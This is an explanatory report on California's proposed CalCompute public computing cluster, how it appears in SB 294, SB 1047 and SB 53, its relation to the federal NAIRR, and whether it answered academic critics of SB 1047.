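# CalCompute, the National AI Research Resource and Academic Criticism of AI Bills

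## Why would a bill on AI safety include a public computing cluster?

CalCompute is a planned public cloud computing cluster in California for researchers and startups that cannot afford the computing power needed for modern artificial intelligence. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a federal program with a similar purpose. CalCompute became law in 2025 as one section of SB 53, a statute about catastrophic risks from AI. It had already appeared in SB 1047, a more ambitious safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. Several well-known academics opposed SB 1047, partly because they expected it to hurt university research. An earlier bill, SB 294, had proposed CalCompute before their campaign began, which is evidence against the suspicion that SB 1047's author included the cluster to placate them. But it doesn't rule that out, because a provision can take on a new use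 after it is drafted.

### Compute, and who has it

In the AI industry, "compute" means processing power, most of it from specialised chips (GPUs) in large data centers. An AI model like those behind ChatGPT is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or "weights", which start out more or less random. To train the model, a computer runs text through it, measures how badly it predicted each next word fragment, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The computer repeats this for trillions of fragments.

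As a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six arithmetic operations (FLOPs) per weight per fragment of text. A model with one trillion weights and 17 trillion fragments of training text therefore needs roughly 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^26, FLOPs. Developers have generally got better models by increasing both the number of weights and the amount of text, and the computation required grows with the product of the two.

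Both California bills also set their threshold for the largest models at 10^26 operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) sets a minimum of 10^20 operations per second in its definition of a "computing cluster." At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would need about twelve days for a training run of 10^26 operations. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the California cluster, puts the trial version of NAIRR at about 3.77 × 10^18 operations per second, equivalent to about 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The same run would occupy all of that capacity for ten months, leaving none for other researchers, and would take longer in practice because real training falls well short of theoretical speed. The coalition has an interest in making existing programs look small, but even if the true capacity were double its figure, the run would take five months.

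Cost is another reason to include a public cluster. SB 1047 was aimed chiefly at models whose training compute cost more than $100 million. A company can spend that much because it expects to sell the result, but a university has to find the money in grants and general budgets and divide it among many laboratories with different needs. KQED's *Why California's Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* reports that the California Community Colleges, which form the country's largest higher education system, want $21 million in state money next year for an AI network that depends less on outside suppliers. That money would go towards alternatives to commercial AI products rather than a frontier training run, so the two sums aren't directly comparable, but the request suggests how much a public college system thinks it can ask for.

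Researchers can rent computing power instead of owning it. Most of what they can rent belongs to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which hold two-thirds of the global cloud market, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition.

### Two bills and two programs

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of "covered models" (those trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute, plus some expensive modifications of them) to write safety protocols, be able to shut a model down fully, and undergo yearly outside audits. Both houses had passed the bill by 29 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by their size and ignored how risky their uses were. The message does not mention CalCompute.

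Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor to SB 1047, exactly a year after vetoing the earlier bill. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of such models must publish certain facts about them and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenues above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The act also protects employees who report dangers.

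Both bills include CalCompute in nearly the same words. Each sets up a 14-member consortium, drawn from universities, labour organisations, public interest groups and technical experts, to design the cluster and report to the legislature, but neither requires anyone to build it. The consortium must try to place the cluster within the University of California. Under SB 53 the report is due by 1 January 2027, but in May 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition reported that the consortium still had no members.

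The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers and teachers across the United States access to computing, data and models. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine, opened a trial version called the NAIRR Pilot in January 2024. Other agencies and companies contributed to it.

### The stated reasons for the cluster

The people behind the bills gave more than one reason for including a computing cluster in legislation about bioweapons and cyberattacks. In the findings of SB 1047, the California Legislature set two goals for the state: avoiding the most severe risks of AI, and making sure that academic researchers and startups have access to compute "in addition to large companies." On this view, the cluster promotes AI while the safety rules restrain it. Wiener used this pairing to argue for SB 53. His author's statement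 in the Assembly's floor analysis presents the bill as a demonstration that "safety does not stifle success" (California Legislature, 2025).

CalCompute also had a more direct link to safety. The same analysis describes it as a cluster for AI research and safety testing, and The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* noted in August 2024 that CalCompute's purposes in SB 1047 included research into the safe deployment of large models. Outsiders who want to test a large model for dangerous abilities need a lot of hardware just to run it.

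The third reason is competition, which has little to do with safety. Natalie Foster, president of the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group focused on economic power, argued in CalMatters' *If California actually wants to lead on AI* that three companies control the infrastructure of AI and that a public option would weaken their control, much as the postal service gives people an alternative to private carriers. A related organisation, Economic Security California Action, was one of three outside sponsors of SB 53, according to another bill analysis by the California Legislature (2025). Outside sponsors in California help draft and promote bills, so at least one of the groups behind SB 53 came from a movement that wanted public computing to increase competition.

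### Open weights and the entrenchment complaint

Most leading AI companies keep their models' weights private and let customers send in questions over the internet. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, study and modify. Meta's Llama, the best-known American example at the time of SB 1047, had been downloaded more than 300 million times by August 2024, according to The Markup.

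Published weights let a university laboratory study a model it could never afford to train, using a modest number of chips. The laboratory can retrain the model slightly and see what changes, trace how its internal numbers respond to a given sentence, or switch parts of it off. It can also repeat the experiment on the identical model a year later. A researcher working through a company's website usually sees little beyond the model's answers, and the company may alter or withdraw the model at any time. Published weights therefore save universities a great deal of compute, but even these experiments need hardware.

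This is why academics worried about a law that would have imposed duties on hardly any university. The simplest form of the entrenchment complaint is that regulation costs money that a large company can afford but a small developer or a university cannot, so rules written to restrain large companies end up protecting them. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, made this case against SB 53 on behalf of startups in a letter that the California Legislature's floor analysis reproduces.

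The complaint is weak against these two bills as a claim about direct compliance costs. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had duties only after spending more than $100 million on training a model, or more than $10 million on fine-tuning (training further) a model that the bill already covered. The heaviest duties in SB 53 begin at $500 million in revenue. The complaint is stronger as a claim about indirect effects, because a developer that fears blame for what strangers do with its published weights may stop publishing them, which would deprive everyone downstream of the material they work with. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) reports that Fei-Fei Li, codirector of Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute, made this kind of argument about SB 1047's shutdown requirement. Wiener answered that amendments had limited key duties to models still under the developer's control.

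A public cluster would help a laboratory that has model weights but lacks the chips to use them. To replace weights that developers stop releasing, it would have to be big enough to train comparable models from scratch.

### Authorising a program and paying for it

A legislature can create a program without funding it. Saturno (2023), in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, a guide for members of Congress, distinguishes authorisations from appropriations. An authorisation gives the government authority to act and can establish a program and set its rules, but it provides no funding. An appropriation lets an agency commit money and make payments from the Treasury for a stated purpose, usually within a stated period. Congress is supposed to authorise first and appropriate afterwards. This separation comes from House and Senate rules rather than the Constitution, so Congress can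 also fund something it never authorised.

Congress often appropriates less than it authorises. It authorised $28.8 billion for three science agencies in fiscal year 2025 under the CHIPS and Science Act, and the Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Gaps Continues to Stifle Scientific Competitiveness* put the gap between authorised and appropriated money at over $8 billion. Appropriations for the NSF, one of the three agencies, have mostly been lower than the authorised amounts since fiscal year 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*.

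CalCompute is less secure than an ordinary underfunded program. Under SB 53, the whole CalCompute section takes effect "only upon an appropriation", and the act appropriated nothing. Until the Legislature provides the money, nobody is legally required even to convene the consortium. SB 1047 had a similar condition.

The state's Government Operations Agency estimated that the consortium's work, which has to be funded first, would cost only $2.5 million. Building and running the machines is a separate cost that the consortium is supposed to estimate. New York's comparable university project, Empire AI, is a $400 million initiative. "California created CalCompute" could therefore mean that the Government Code provides for the cluster, that someone has funded a plan for it, or that researchers are using it.

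### Four tests for a concession

A concession is a provision that a bill's author adds or changes because opponents asked for it. SB 1047 offers a fairly clear example, unrelated to computing. The AI company Anthropic said it would support the bill if Wiener made certain amendments, including removing a proposed state office, the Frontier Models Division. The amended bill dropped the office, and Anthropic then announced what Kohler calls measured support. A claim that CalCompute was a concession to academics should rest on similar evidence that academics asked for a computing cluster before the bill included one and softened their criticism afterward. It should also show that the cluster was funded, because a promise of computing power is worth little until somebody pays for it.

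One test of whether the provision was a concession to critics is whether it followed their criticism. A clause that existed before anyone complained cannot have begun as a reply, but its author may have enlarged it, or kept it when it was under threat, in response to later complaints. A change between drafts would be evidence of this. Timing is more useful for ruling out a concession than for proving one, because many amendments follow criticism without being caused by it.

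A public computing cluster answers the critics if they asked for computing power, but not if they asked for a narrower shutdown rule or protection for people who publish weights, even if they might welcome it for other reasons.

*Delivery* depends on whether the legislature funded the program and whether researchers used it. It ranges from funding for a plan, to funding for machines, to academics using those machines.

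Critics of an AI bill can change position for reasons unrelated to compute, so a change alone doesn't show that a computing cluster persuaded them. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked an expert group led by Li and two colleagues to study how California should approach frontier AI. When he signed SB 53, the California Governor's Office (2025) published a statement from the group welcoming the act as a move towards transparency and "trust but verify". The tone is notably different from Li's attack on SB 1047, but the praise is for the disclosure rules, so it is poor evidence that a computing cluster persuaded anybody.

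A provision that fails these tests could still be a bargaining chip, which its author values mainly for the support it brings and can trade away or leave unfunded. Signs of this would be that the author promotes the cluster to wavering groups while the bill is pending, gives it up when a vote requires it, and doesn't seek money for it once the bill passes. Lack of funding alone proves little, since Congress underfunds science programs it plainly likes and a tight state budget can leave a cluster without money.

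If CalCompute was a policy aim in its own right, and not a way to win votes for the bill, we would expect the proposal to be older than the dispute, advocates to want the cluster with or without the safety rules, and similar projects to exist in places with no such bill to pass. Some of this evidence exists. Foster urged lawmakers to save CalCompute in a January 2025 article, after SB 1047 had been vetoed and there were no more votes to win for it. Foster could also cite public computing projects in New York and the United Kingdom.

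These explanations are compatible. Foster's organisation could have wanted the cluster as a check on three cloud companies, and Wiener could have shared that aim while also noticing that the cluster attracted allies with little interest in catastrophic risk. In the letter of support for SB 53 included in the California Legislature's floor analysis, the Secure AI Project and a coalition of technology equity groups recommend the disclosure rules and the cluster as a package. Legislators seldom record which reason was decisive. Their conduct is more informative when their reasons favour different choices, as happens after a bill passes, when the cluster can no longer win it votes but still needs $2.5 million.

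## What did academic critics of SB 1047 object to?

Most of the academics who opposed SB 1047 feared losing open-weight models, and some thought the science of AI risk was too immature to write into law. These academics seldom complained about computing power. The most prominent exception was Li (2024), *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm ...*, published in Fortune on 6 August 2024, about three weeks before the final votes. Li argued that universities' lack of computing power would make the bill hurt them more, but she did not discuss the public cluster that the bill proposed.

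### Liability and the "kill switch"

Li argued first that SB 1047 would punish developers for other people's conduct. If somebody misused a model, she wrote, the bill would hold both that person and the original developer liable. Because no developer can predict every use of a model, she expected developers to "pull back and act defensively".

Li's criticism makes the liability sound broader than it was. SB 1047's duties applied only to the largest models and concerned "critical harms", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that does at least $500 million of damage. The bill would not have penalized a company whose model wrote spam or libel. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) also pointed out that the bill did not make companies strictly liable. A developer would have been liable for a catastrophe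 only if it had also failed to take the precautions the bill required. When Li wrote, however, the bill still required "reasonable assurance" against such harms, which amendments softened to "reasonable care" later that month.

Her worry is still valid in a narrower form. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi explained how the bill divided responsibility, writing on behalf of Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored it. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model would take over responsibility for its safety from the original developer. The original developer stayed responsible below that amount, and nearly all fine-tuning costs far less. A company such as Meta would therefore have had to consider what a stranger with a few thousand dollars might do to its weights, and might have kept them private.

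Li used the term "kill switch" for the bill's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. She thought people would hesitate to build on programs that someone might delete. But a company has no way to shut down a copy of its model that a university has downloaded to its own disk. If the requirement had covered such copies, no developer could have complied while publishing a covered model's weights, so the clause would have banned open release in practice. If it covered only models within the developer's control, as Gandhi and Wiener maintained, the deletion Li feared could not happen. The text that passed supports their reading.

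Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, repeated the objection in a letter to Wiener published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She wrote that no entrepreneur would build a product on a system that its developer could shut down at any time. But businesses that rent access to closed models already accept that risk, and many have built products on them.

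### What students would lose

Li predicted that SB 1047 would be a "death knell to academic AI". She argued that computer science students study open-weight models and that universities cannot train the next generation of researchers without access to models and data.

The bill would not have covered the models those students were using. Meta's largest open-weight model at the time, Llama 3.1, has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token puts its training at a little under 4 × 10^25 operations, well below the bill's threshold of 10^26. Li's fear makes sense only for the successors to such models, which might exceed the threshold and then be kept private.

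Lofgren offered one precedent for this. Meta, a major publisher of open weights, had recently decided not to release its advanced multimodal models in Europe because of European rules. That decision applied to only one region, though, and concerned a different law. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who founded Creative Commons, which writes licences for sharing work freely, expected SB 1047 to have the opposite effect. He thought it would make open models safer and therefore more popular with developers, who would run less risk of causing harm and being liable for it. The bill was vetoed, so neither prediction was tested.

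### Academic models and the $100 million line

Li called the bill's threshold arbitrary. She said it covered models that used a certain amount of computing power or cost $100 million to train, although the bill that passed required both. She conceded that academic models fell below the threshold, but argued that some might exceed it later. She thought the country should shift investment towards public-sector AI, which would lead universities to train larger models. The state would then require universities with models above the threshold to have the same safety protocols and yearly audits as Google.

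The logic is sound, since SB 1047's duties depended on a model's size and cost, regardless of who trained it. But to be covered, a university would have had to spend more than $100 million on computing for a single model. That is a quarter of the funding for New York's Empire AI project, and public programs are meant to share their machines among many laboratories. Cheaper chips would not have brought universities under the bill either, because a model that reached 10^26 operations for $20 million would still have fallen below its cost threshold.

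Li also doesn't explain why a university with a model as powerful as a leading company's should be exempt from the duties that apply to the company. Having fewer lawyers and safety engineers would be a reason to help the university comply rather than exempt it.

A CalCompute cluster big enough to train replacements for withheld open-weight models could trigger the regulation Li warned about, so more public computing strengthens her objection on this point.

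### Computing power in Li's article

The critics complained about a lack of computing power once, when Li wrote that students and researchers were "already at such a data and computation disadvantage compared to Big Tech" and that a kill switch would discourage them further. She then wrote that the country should be "doubling down on public-sector AI investment". She also recalled telling President Biden that AI education and research needed a "moonshot mentality".

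These are requests for public money, and a state computing cluster would be one way to spend it. Yet she never mentions CalCompute, the cluster proposed in the bill she was criticising. She had helped to found NAIRR, so she is very unlikely to have overlooked the idea of public computing. Perhaps she thought an unfunded state cluster was too minor to mention, or preferred a federal program.

She closed her article by saying that AI policy must support open-source development, set uniform and well-reasoned rules, and build consumer confidence. She offered to work with Wiener on a better bill and did not make computing power a condition. Her article suggests that he would have had to revise the liability and shutdown clauses to satisfy her.

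### Petitions from the universities

Researchers at the University of California made a more technical case. CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce and an opponent of the bill, reported on a statement of opposition from faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students at seven UC campuses: Berkeley, Davis, Los Angeles, Riverside, San Diego, Santa Barbara and Santa Cruz. Postdocs and graduate students at Stanford and the University of Southern California also signed. *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047*, compiled by Context Fund, another opponent, counts 43 academics in California, 21 elsewhere and six people from industry among the signers. Seventy signers is not many for seven large research campuses, though we can infer little from that about what their colleagues thought.

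The signers called SB 1047 "fundamentally wrongheaded" and said it addressed "questionably real problems using scientifically unfounded methods". They predicted that it would harm education, research and economic development. In CalChamber's account, they objected that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models, that forecasts of AI risk and assessments of models' "capability" were unscientific, and that the bill's near-term exemptions for open-weight models were insufficient. The complaint about exemptions is the closest to a specific demand, and Wiener could have met it only by changing the regulatory part of the bill. Neither organisation reports that the signers complained about a lack of chips.

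Under a central requirement of SB 1047, developers would have had to judge, before releasing a covered model, whether it could help someone cause a critical harm. The usual method is to give the model tasks that resemble parts of a dangerous activity, then estimate what a person could achieve with that much help. The UC signers did not think anybody could do this scientifically. A group of academics at Stanford RegLab saw the dispute over SB 1047 as a sign that there was no agreed evidence for researchers and policy experts, who disagreed about which risks to put first, whether and when those risks would arrive, and who should be responsible for them. More computing power would help outside researchers run tests of dangerous capabilities, but it wouldn't settle how to interpret the results.

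Staff and alumni of Caltech wrote of "burdensome and unrealistic regulations" that would threaten their ability to advance research. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also complained of entrenchment, though his concern was market power more than universities. Context Fund quotes his prediction that the bill would "empower people with more resources" while governments neglected antitrust law.

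After the Legislature passed the bill, opponents collected 228 signatures for *Open Letter*, a petition asking Newsom to veto it. The first three signers were the Berkeley computer scientists Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia. Most of the others were founders, investors and engineers, so the total is a poor measure of academic opinion. Some affiliations are incomplete. Yann LeCun, for example, signed as a professor at New York University but was also chief AI scientist at Meta.

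The short petition warned of harm to open-source development, investment and small businesses, and did not mention computing. Academics who added comments raised similar objections. Gonzalez said the bill would "kill open-source development of models", on which AI research, including safety research, depends. Surya Ganguli of Stanford asked the governor to regulate uses of AI instead.

William Wang of UC Santa Barbara objected that SB 1047 would divert resources "away from core academic programs" at UC campuses, but didn't explain how. The bill's safety duties would hardly have affected a campus, so Wang may have meant that CalCompute, which the bill proposed that the university host, would be a burden rather than a help.

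### The letters from Congress

Eight California Democrats in the US House made many of the same points. In a letter of 15 August, they told Newsom they would support a veto if the Assembly passed the bill as it stood. Lofgren and Anna Eshoo signed it along with Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, Lou Correa, Ro Khanna and Scott Peters. Roll Call (2024) quotes their view that it was "unreasonable to expect developers to completely control what end users do". Unlike Li, they also argued that a developer could hardly guarantee how people would use a model without intruding on their privacy.

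After Wiener amended the bill, Lofgren and Eshoo wrote again on 19 August, this time to the Speaker of the Assembly. They acknowledged the improvements but still opposed the bill (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They argued that a California rule against releasing certain models would achieve little, because a developer in another state could release them and Californians could download them. To prevent attacks with biological or chemical weapons, they preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make the weapons.

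Lofgren and Eshoo also argued that the bill could entrench large firms in another way. Supporters often said that only a few large firms would have to comply. Lofgren and Eshoo replied that those firms could then gain influence over the regulator and use it to protect their position. This argument does not depend on small developers paying compliance costs, so the $100 million threshold does not address it.

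Unlike Li, the two representatives discussed the cluster. Lofgren told Wiener in a letter on 7 August that she supported "CalCompute research" and the whistleblower protections, but she urged the Legislature to put the bill aside. On 19 August she and Eshoo again said that they would support CalCompute, but noted that its funding sources "remain unclear". Their support for the cluster did not change their position on the bill. After the veto, Lofgren said in a statement from the House Science Committee Democrats that rules on AI risk should be based on empirical data and that the issue should be handled at the federal level.

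Lofgren and Eshoo listed NAIRR among their efforts to strengthen research on AI risks, and Eshoo had introduced the CREATE AI Act, a 2023 bill to establish NAIRR in law. So they already wanted public computing and could pursue it in Congress without accepting Wiener's safety rules in exchange.

Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, opposed the bill separately on 16 August. According to CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes*, she said that California should enable "small entrepreneurs and academia", not big tech, to dominate. SB 1047's findings gave a similar purpose for CalCompute. MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, later asked the bill's critics in Congress to lead on the provisions they had said they supported, first among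 them whistleblower protection.

### The academics who supported the bill

Berkeley had professors on both sides. Stuart Russell, who directs a center there on keeping AI under human control, signed the letter of support with Lessig and the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Geoffrey Hinton of Toronto. They sent it to state leaders the day after Li's article appeared. *In Support of SB 1047*, by Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who had just finished two years' leave at OpenAI, also backed the bill. The bill's sponsors counted more than 70 academic researchers among its supporters, roughly as many people as signed the UC statement.

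Bengio and three other professors called SB 1047 the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. They noted that it set up no licensing system and left companies to assess their own risks. Opponents had said startups would leave the state. The professors answered that only the largest startups could afford to spend $100 million training a model, and that a company would gain nothing by moving its headquarters because the bill applied to anyone doing business in California. Large developers had also voluntarily promised to do much of what the bill required.

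This reply addressed investors more than Li, since the professors did not discuss open weights, university research or CalCompute. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee also relied on the $100 million threshold when it called the requirements "not onerous", and a supporter writing in CalMatters (2024) promised most startups and researchers "business as usual". But Li had already granted that academic models fell below that threshold, and was worried about what companies would stop giving away.

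Both sides accepted that the exact nature and timing of the risks were uncertain. Bengio and colleagues still judged the risks probable enough to justify testing at once, while the UC signers thought the uncertainty disqualified the bill. The main question is whether it would be worse to impose duties on a few rich companies too early or to have none in place when a dangerous model arrives. Gandhi sided with Bengio and colleagues and disputed Lofgren's claim that the bill bound developers to federal testing guidance that did not yet exist. Gandhi replied that the bill did not require developers to follow the guidance, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had released guidance in July 2024.

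Gandhi also cited CalCompute in answering the charge that SB 1047 would slow open-source development, along with the $10 million rule on fine-tuning and the limit on the shutdown requirement. CalCompute, Gandhi said, would give academics and open-source developers the computing power "they need to continue driving safety and innovation". Unlike CalCompute, the fine-tuning rule and the shutdown limit reduce a company's reasons for withholding its weights. Wiener may have included the cluster for a different reason, but by late August 2024 a co-sponsor was presenting it as an answer to academic concerns.

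### Which objections could more computing answer?

Some of SB 1047's opponents supported an AI safety bill the following year. Decoded's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes* reported that AI scholars had endorsed State Senator Jerry McNerney's bill on voluntary testing, and attributed the change to the bill's narrower reach. This explanation is consistent with the objections to SB 1047, most of which Wiener could have met only by redrafting the bill's duties. The table covers a scenario in which the state had funded and built CalCompute, and does not cover whether each objection was correct.

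| Objection | Could more computing answer it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Universities have far less computing power than large companies | Yes, if the cluster is large enough | A cluster supplies what is missing, although the shortage of data would remain |
| Companies would stop releasing the open-weight models that researchers study | Partly | Academics could train substitutes, but matching the withheld models would take a cluster of frontier scale |
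| Risk forecasts and capability tests are unscientific | Partly | Outside researchers could run more tests, but they would still need agreed methods |
| The bill would entrench large companies | Partly | Cheaper computing lowers one barrier for small developers and does nothing about large firms' influence over regulators |
| Developers would be liable for other people's misuse | No | This depends on the legal standard and on who counts as responsible for a modified model |
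| The shutdown requirement would deter people from building on open models | No | This depends on which copies of a model the requirement covers |
| The exemptions for open-weight models are insufficient | No | Only a change to the exemptions would help |
| The threshold would reach universities if public investment grew | No | A very large public cluster would make this more likely |
| The bill ignores present harms such as bias and deepfakes | No | This is a complaint about the subject of the law |
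| AI risk is a matter for the federal government | No | A state cluster does not change who should regulate |

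## Was CalCompute added to SB 1047 to win over academics?

No. State Senator Scott Wiener proposed CalCompute in September 2023, five months before he introduced SB 1047 and eleven months before Li's article in Fortune. He changed SB 1047 in response to open-source and academic objections, but nearly all of those changes were to the safety rules. The plans for CalCompute became less ambitious while opposition to the bill grew. There is better evidence that CalCompute helped keep the bill's supporters together, since one of the bill's three co-sponsors seems to have cared more about public computing than about catastrophic risk.

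### SB 294

Senator Scott Wiener first proposed CalCompute in SB 294, the Safety in Artificial Intelligence Act. This was an "intent bill", which sets out the Legislature's aims without the full legal text needed to carry them out. Legislators sometimes publish one to collect comments before writing the real bill. The proposal, as Wiener's office described it in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, already had most of the parts of SB 1047. Developers of the largest models would have had to test them for dangers and disclose their plans, and would have been liable for foreseeable harm. Cloud companies would have had to check the identity of their biggest customers. The state would also have created CalCompute, a computing cluster for AI researchers and smaller developers, housed in California's public university system.

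Wiener's office said CalCompute built on Stanford's proposal for a National Research Cloud. That proposal was a forerunner of NAIRR, and Li's institute had promoted it, so the idea for the cluster came partly from the institution of SB 1047's best-known academic critic. Wiener also said he had consulted experts in industry and academia before publishing SB 294. One of them may have asked for a cluster, but a suggestion made during drafting is not a concession to opponents.

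The dates don't rule out that Wiener included the cluster to head off criticism that nobody had made yet. It was easy to predict in 2023 that someone would accuse an AI safety bill of hurting small developers. Wiener's office presented the cluster as a way to keep California "the center of AI innovation" and to steer research towards safety. Roy Bahat, head of the venture capital firm Bloomberg Beta, welcomed SB 294 and called for more public research money "along with appropriate limits on AI". So Wiener probably saw the cluster as a counterweight to the safety rules from the beginning. But the evidence doesn't show that he had university researchers in particular in mind, and small businesses feature at least as prominently in the announcement.

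### From a cluster to a plan for a cluster

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. That version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), directed the state's Department of Technology to hire consultants "to create" CalCompute, which would focus primarily on research into the safe deployment of large models and on "equitable innovation". The consultants had to include people from national laboratories and public universities. They were to study the dominant cloud providers and their prices, determine who could use CalCompute and for what, and consider whether it would help the state keep its technology staff. They also had to assess what computing resources California could use in a security, health or natural disaster emergency.

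The cluster no longer had a guaranteed place in the university system. The section would take effect only if a budget act provided money for it, and that condition stayed in every later version. SB 1047 never included any funding for CalCompute, so the Legislature did not remove funding late in the process as part of a deal.

In June, Wiener promised to place CalCompute in the university system instead of the Department of Technology. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for its hearing on 18 June, listed this among several parts of the bill that he had agreed to keep working on. Of all the changes to CalCompute, this is the one most likely to have pleased academics, but the committee did not explain it, and it restored what Wiener had proposed in 2023. The promise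 also came seven weeks before Li's article.

The wording took longer to change. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as amended on 3 July, still required consultants hired by the Department of Technology to create the cluster. The only visible gain for academics was that the consultants now had to include representatives of "universities" rather than "public universities", which allowed for representatives of Stanford and Caltech. The redesign came between then and the final votes on 28 and 29 August. The version that passed required a consortium to write "a framework for the creation of" CalCompute and send it to the Legislature by 1 January 2026.

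| | SB 294, September 2023 | SB 1047 as introduced, February 2024 | SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home of the cluster | Public university system | Not specified; the Department of Technology is in charge | University of California, if possible |
| Who does the work | Not specified | Consultants hired by the department | A consortium of 14 people |
| What they must produce | A cluster | A cluster, with yearly progress reports | A framework for a cluster |
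| Main purpose | Research into safe development, and access for small developers | Research into safe deployment, and "equitable innovation" | Research that benefits the public, and wider access to computing |
| Condition | Not specified | Money in a budget act | Money in a budget act |

The last version would have given a historian or a climate scientist a stronger claim on the cluster, because it was meant to support research that benefits the public, while the earlier version's primary focus was AI safety research. But the last version no longer required the state to build anything, even after the Legislature funded the section. That difference is smaller than it looks, because the consultants in the earlier version also had to write a plan, and they could not have built a data centre without a much larger appropriation. Still, weakening the promise of a cluster would have been a strange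 way for Wiener to try to win over professors in August 2024.

The reason for the redesign is unclear, though cost is one possibility. In August the bill had to get through the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which looks at what bills would cost the state, and a committee that writes a report is much cheaper than a computing cluster. Labour unions also seem to have influenced some of the new wording. The consortium had to include representatives of labour organisations, and its report had to recommend how CalCompute could give priority to the existing public sector workforce. The state council of the Service Employees International Union, which represents many public employees, was listed as a supporter of the bill by June.

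Another ally, the Future of Life Institute, may have had a small influence. In the spring the institute, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risks, supported the bill but warned about a clause that let the Department of Technology accept private donations for CalCompute. It argued that the donors would probably be the companies that the bill regulated, and that the state could become reluctant to regulate them if the cluster depended on their donations. It asked for limits on donors and priority for public money. The final text still let the University of California accept donations, but it would have required the consortium to describe in detail any proposed partnership with a technology company.

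### Who wanted the cluster

SB 1047's three co-sponsors described the bill differently. Economic Security California Action wanted public computing to increase competition. Its announcement of the bill, *Landmark CA legislation would create ‘public cloud’ allowing equitable AI access* (2024), opens with CalCompute and then covers safety testing. The group's director, Teri Olle, said that "a handful of corporate actors" dominated the AI market. She argued that people with good ideas in science or medicine could not pursue them without computing power, and that technology developed to serve the public could act as a safeguard against companies that use AI to amass power and profit. Someone who read only this announcement could think SB 1047 was mainly a public computing bill with some safety rules added.

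The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, by contrast, wrote to the Senate mainly about the risk of human extinction from AI and new dangerous abilities in the next generation of models. The fund is the political arm of the organisation behind a 2023 statement, signed by many leading AI researchers and executives, that called the extinction risk a global priority. It did mention academics elsewhere. At the launch, the fund's Nathan Calvin praised the bill for avoiding severe risks while making AI accessible to academic researchers and startups, as Senator Scott Wiener's office reported in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*. In June the fund told the Assembly committee that the bill would help in "leveling the playing field for academics and startups".

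Encode Justice, the youth advocacy group, at first talked only about guardrails. Its founder, Sneha Revanur, did not mention CalCompute in a statement for the launch. In its letter to the Senate, the group reassured academics that the bill would not burden them, but did not mention computing power. Gandhi did not cite CalCompute on Encode's behalf as a benefit to academics and open-source developers until late August, after Li and members of Congress had attacked the bill. CalCompute's terms had not become more generous in the meantime, so the change was in how Encode argued for the bill.

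These differences suggest that CalCompute helped Wiener build a coalition. An organisation worried about monopoly and one worried about extinction could both support a bill that offered something to each. It is less clear whether the cluster was proposed before Economic Security California Action got involved. Wiener's announcement of SB 294 does not mention the group, so the group may have suggested the cluster behind the scenes, or may have joined in 2024 because the cluster was already there. The bill also attracted some startup founders. Evan Conrad of the San Francisco Compute Company said at the launch that his company was "excited to see support academic research and startups within the bill".

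The co-sponsor's other main interest was a pricing rule. The first version of SB 1047 required cloud companies and developers of covered models to publish uniform prices and barred them from unlawful price discrimination. Economic Security California Action defended the rule by arguing that the three big cloud companies could favour businesses in which they had a stake. The rule was still in the bill in June but had been removed by the final vote. If Wiener had to choose which parts of the competition agenda to keep, a planning exercise that cost companies nothing would have been much easier to defend than a rule about what they could charge.

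In the same session, Senator Steve Padilla proposed SB 893, which would also have created a public resource for AI research, the California Artificial Intelligence Research Hub. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Research Hub* (2024), the bill had passed the Senate by 37 votes to 0. SB 1047 had passed by 32 to 1. Padilla's bill was a different kind of project, and the committee discussed it largely in terms of access to the state's data. Even so, the vote suggests that a senator who wanted to help AI researchers did not need to do so through a fight over catastrophic risk.

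### What supporters said about academic computing

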